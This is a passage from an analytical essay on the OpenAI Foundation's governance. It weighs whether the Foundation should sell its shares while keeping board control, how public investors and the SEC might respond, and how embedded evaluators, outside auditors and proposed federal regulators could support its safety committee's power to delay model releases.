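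Publishing full records could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. The SSC could instead publish a short notice after engineers had fixed the problem, naming the model and giving the length of the delay and the general reason. Employees who had read several such notices might treat the next delay as routine, whereas in 2023 they had to judge a drastic decision with almost no explanation. But the SSC could avoid publishing much by delaying models through informal questions, which Zico Kolter testified it had often done.

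### Selling the shares and keeping control

The Foundation could change its motives more directly by selling its OpenAI shares. Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation can sell its whole stake and still control the company's board through its Class N stock. Both belong to Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition pressing the Foundation to diversify. David Manheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, wants the Foundation to sell so that it can give away tens of billions of dollars a year.

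Once the Foundation had sold most of its stake, a delay would no longer threaten most of the money it hoped to spend on medical research. In the earlier model of a delayed launch, cutting the stake from 26% to 5% lowers the threshold from 7.2% to about 3.3% for a foundation that would give up 2 cents to avert a dollar of harm. The remaining 5% would still give the Foundation a reason to avoid pointless delays.

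The Foundation would not have to spend the money at once, because the sale itself changes the motive. It could put the proceeds into bonds and a broad range of shares while it built up its grant programmes. This answers Tobias Häberli's objection, made in reply to Manheim, that giving away billions well is very hard. Häberli noted that Coefficient Giving, a large and experienced grant-maker, had directed only a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025.

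Whether selling shares would lead to more good grants depends on OpenAI's future share price. Manheim considers three possibilities. If the company grows steadily, the Foundation's wealth will keep outgrowing its giving unless it sells. If AI transforms the world, later grants will matter less because everyone will be richer. If the shares collapse, the Foundation would have done better to sell at today's price. Another commenter, Michael Townsend, replied that a charity expecting its shares to multiply should wait, because it could give far more later.

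If the Foundation had sold its whole stake for about $130 billion at the restructuring, it would have missed perhaps $145 billion in gains by November 2026. But it could not have known about those gains in advance, and a charity overseeing a dangerous technology has a special reason to prefer a smaller fortune that does not depend on the company's next product launch.

The Foundation would also need to sell or surrender its warrant, if the unpublished terms allow. The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so if the Foundation sold its shares and kept the warrant, its only financial interest in OpenAI would be in extreme success. Not For Private Gain already warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed.

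A slow sale could temporarily make the motive worse. If the Foundation planned to sell $50 billion of shares in the spring, its directors would have a strong reason to avoid bad news in the winter. To limit this problem, they could have an outside manager sell the shares on a fixed timetable. They would probably need such an arrangement after a stock-market listing anyway, because insider-trading law restricts sales by people who know about a dangerous test result before the market does.

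OpenAI might object that the Foundation would be competing with it for investors' money. Selling the whole stake, now worth perhaps $275 billion, over five years would require investors to buy $55 billion of shares a year, almost half of what the company raised in its March 2026 round. Manheim replies that if sales by the Foundation could make the price collapse, the shares were overvalued. But a large sale can temporarily lower the price of even a sound company's shares, and that would matter to OpenAI because it needs to keep selling new shares to pay for computing power.

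The sale would slightly reduce the Foundation's power. While the Foundation holds 22%, the other shareholders need about 85% of their own votes to dismiss a company director against its wishes. After the sale, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation would still choose every replacement.

Selling would not remove the directors' personal conflicts, such as Altman's energy investments.

### What public investors would accept

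Investors have reason to dislike a foundation that controls a company without owning shares in it. If the foundation ordered a delay, they would lose money and it would not, whereas a foundation with shares would lose money alongside them. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes a May 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its governance structure.

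The lawyers were defending a restructuring at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. The nonprofit also had wider powers then, and investors' profits were capped. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has raised $122 billion while the Foundation appointed its whole board. Anthropic has sold shares to the public even though a trust with no economic stake elects four of its seven directors. The founders' large shareholdings may reassure its investors, but the trust's power evidently did not stop them from buying.

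Buyers may insist on paying less. A 5% discount on a $275 billion sale would cost the Foundation about $14 billion, which it could afford. A demand for weaker Class N rights would be much more damaging, so the Foundation should have OpenAI confirm those rights in its charter for the listing before giving up any shares.

In July 2026, Bracy and Aguilar wrote that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) should pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company had fully disclosed its governance risks and what these could cost investors. They also complained that the SEC was proposing lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable listings. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* reports a separate request from state attorneys general, including Montana's Austin Knudsen, who said he was worried about public pension funds.

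The SEC can hold up a listing until a company's documents are complete, but it does not decide whether the company has a good board. It could not make the Foundation sell shares or hire staff. It could, however, require the company to publish some useful documents, because companies normally have to file their important contracts when they list. These might include the private contract behind the SSC's approval right.

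Clear disclosure could also help the SSC's decisions last. Dina reported Altman's remark that the mission comes ahead of the share price. The remark would carry more weight in a prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits. Shareholders who bought after reading it would have less reason to complain about a delay. But OpenAI's earlier investors had also received written warnings, and several still fought to reverse Altman's dismissal. Listing the Foundation's caution among the risks in a prospectus may even encourage investors to demand that the Foundation have weaker rights.

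### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

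These groups have the skills and access that the SSC seems to lack, but they cannot stop a release. They would be most useful to the Foundation if they sent the SSC their unredacted findings before each launch. The Foundation could ask for this under its existing right to the company's resources. OpenAI could still limit what the groups find, because each works within a scope it has agreed with the company.

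The outside auditors that AI companies promised the White House could fill the same gap. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December. Hiring them would carry out a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. In a listed American company, the financial auditor answers to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. An AI auditor at OpenAI could similarly answer to the SSC.

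Congress could go further and replace part of the Foundation's check with government oversight. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

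Unlike a foundation, a regulator could make rules that bind OpenAI's rivals too. If every company had to wait, OpenAI would not lose customers to a less careful competitor. This may be one reason the company supports outside rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments.

Under such a law, the SSC could still apply a stricter standard than the regulator's and question dangerous internal tests that a release rule might not cover. But a regulator might approve a model that the committee wanted to hold back, and OpenAI's managers could then cite that approval to argue against the committee. The Foundation could prepare for that dispute by stating in the SSC's contract that government approval does not override the committee's decision.
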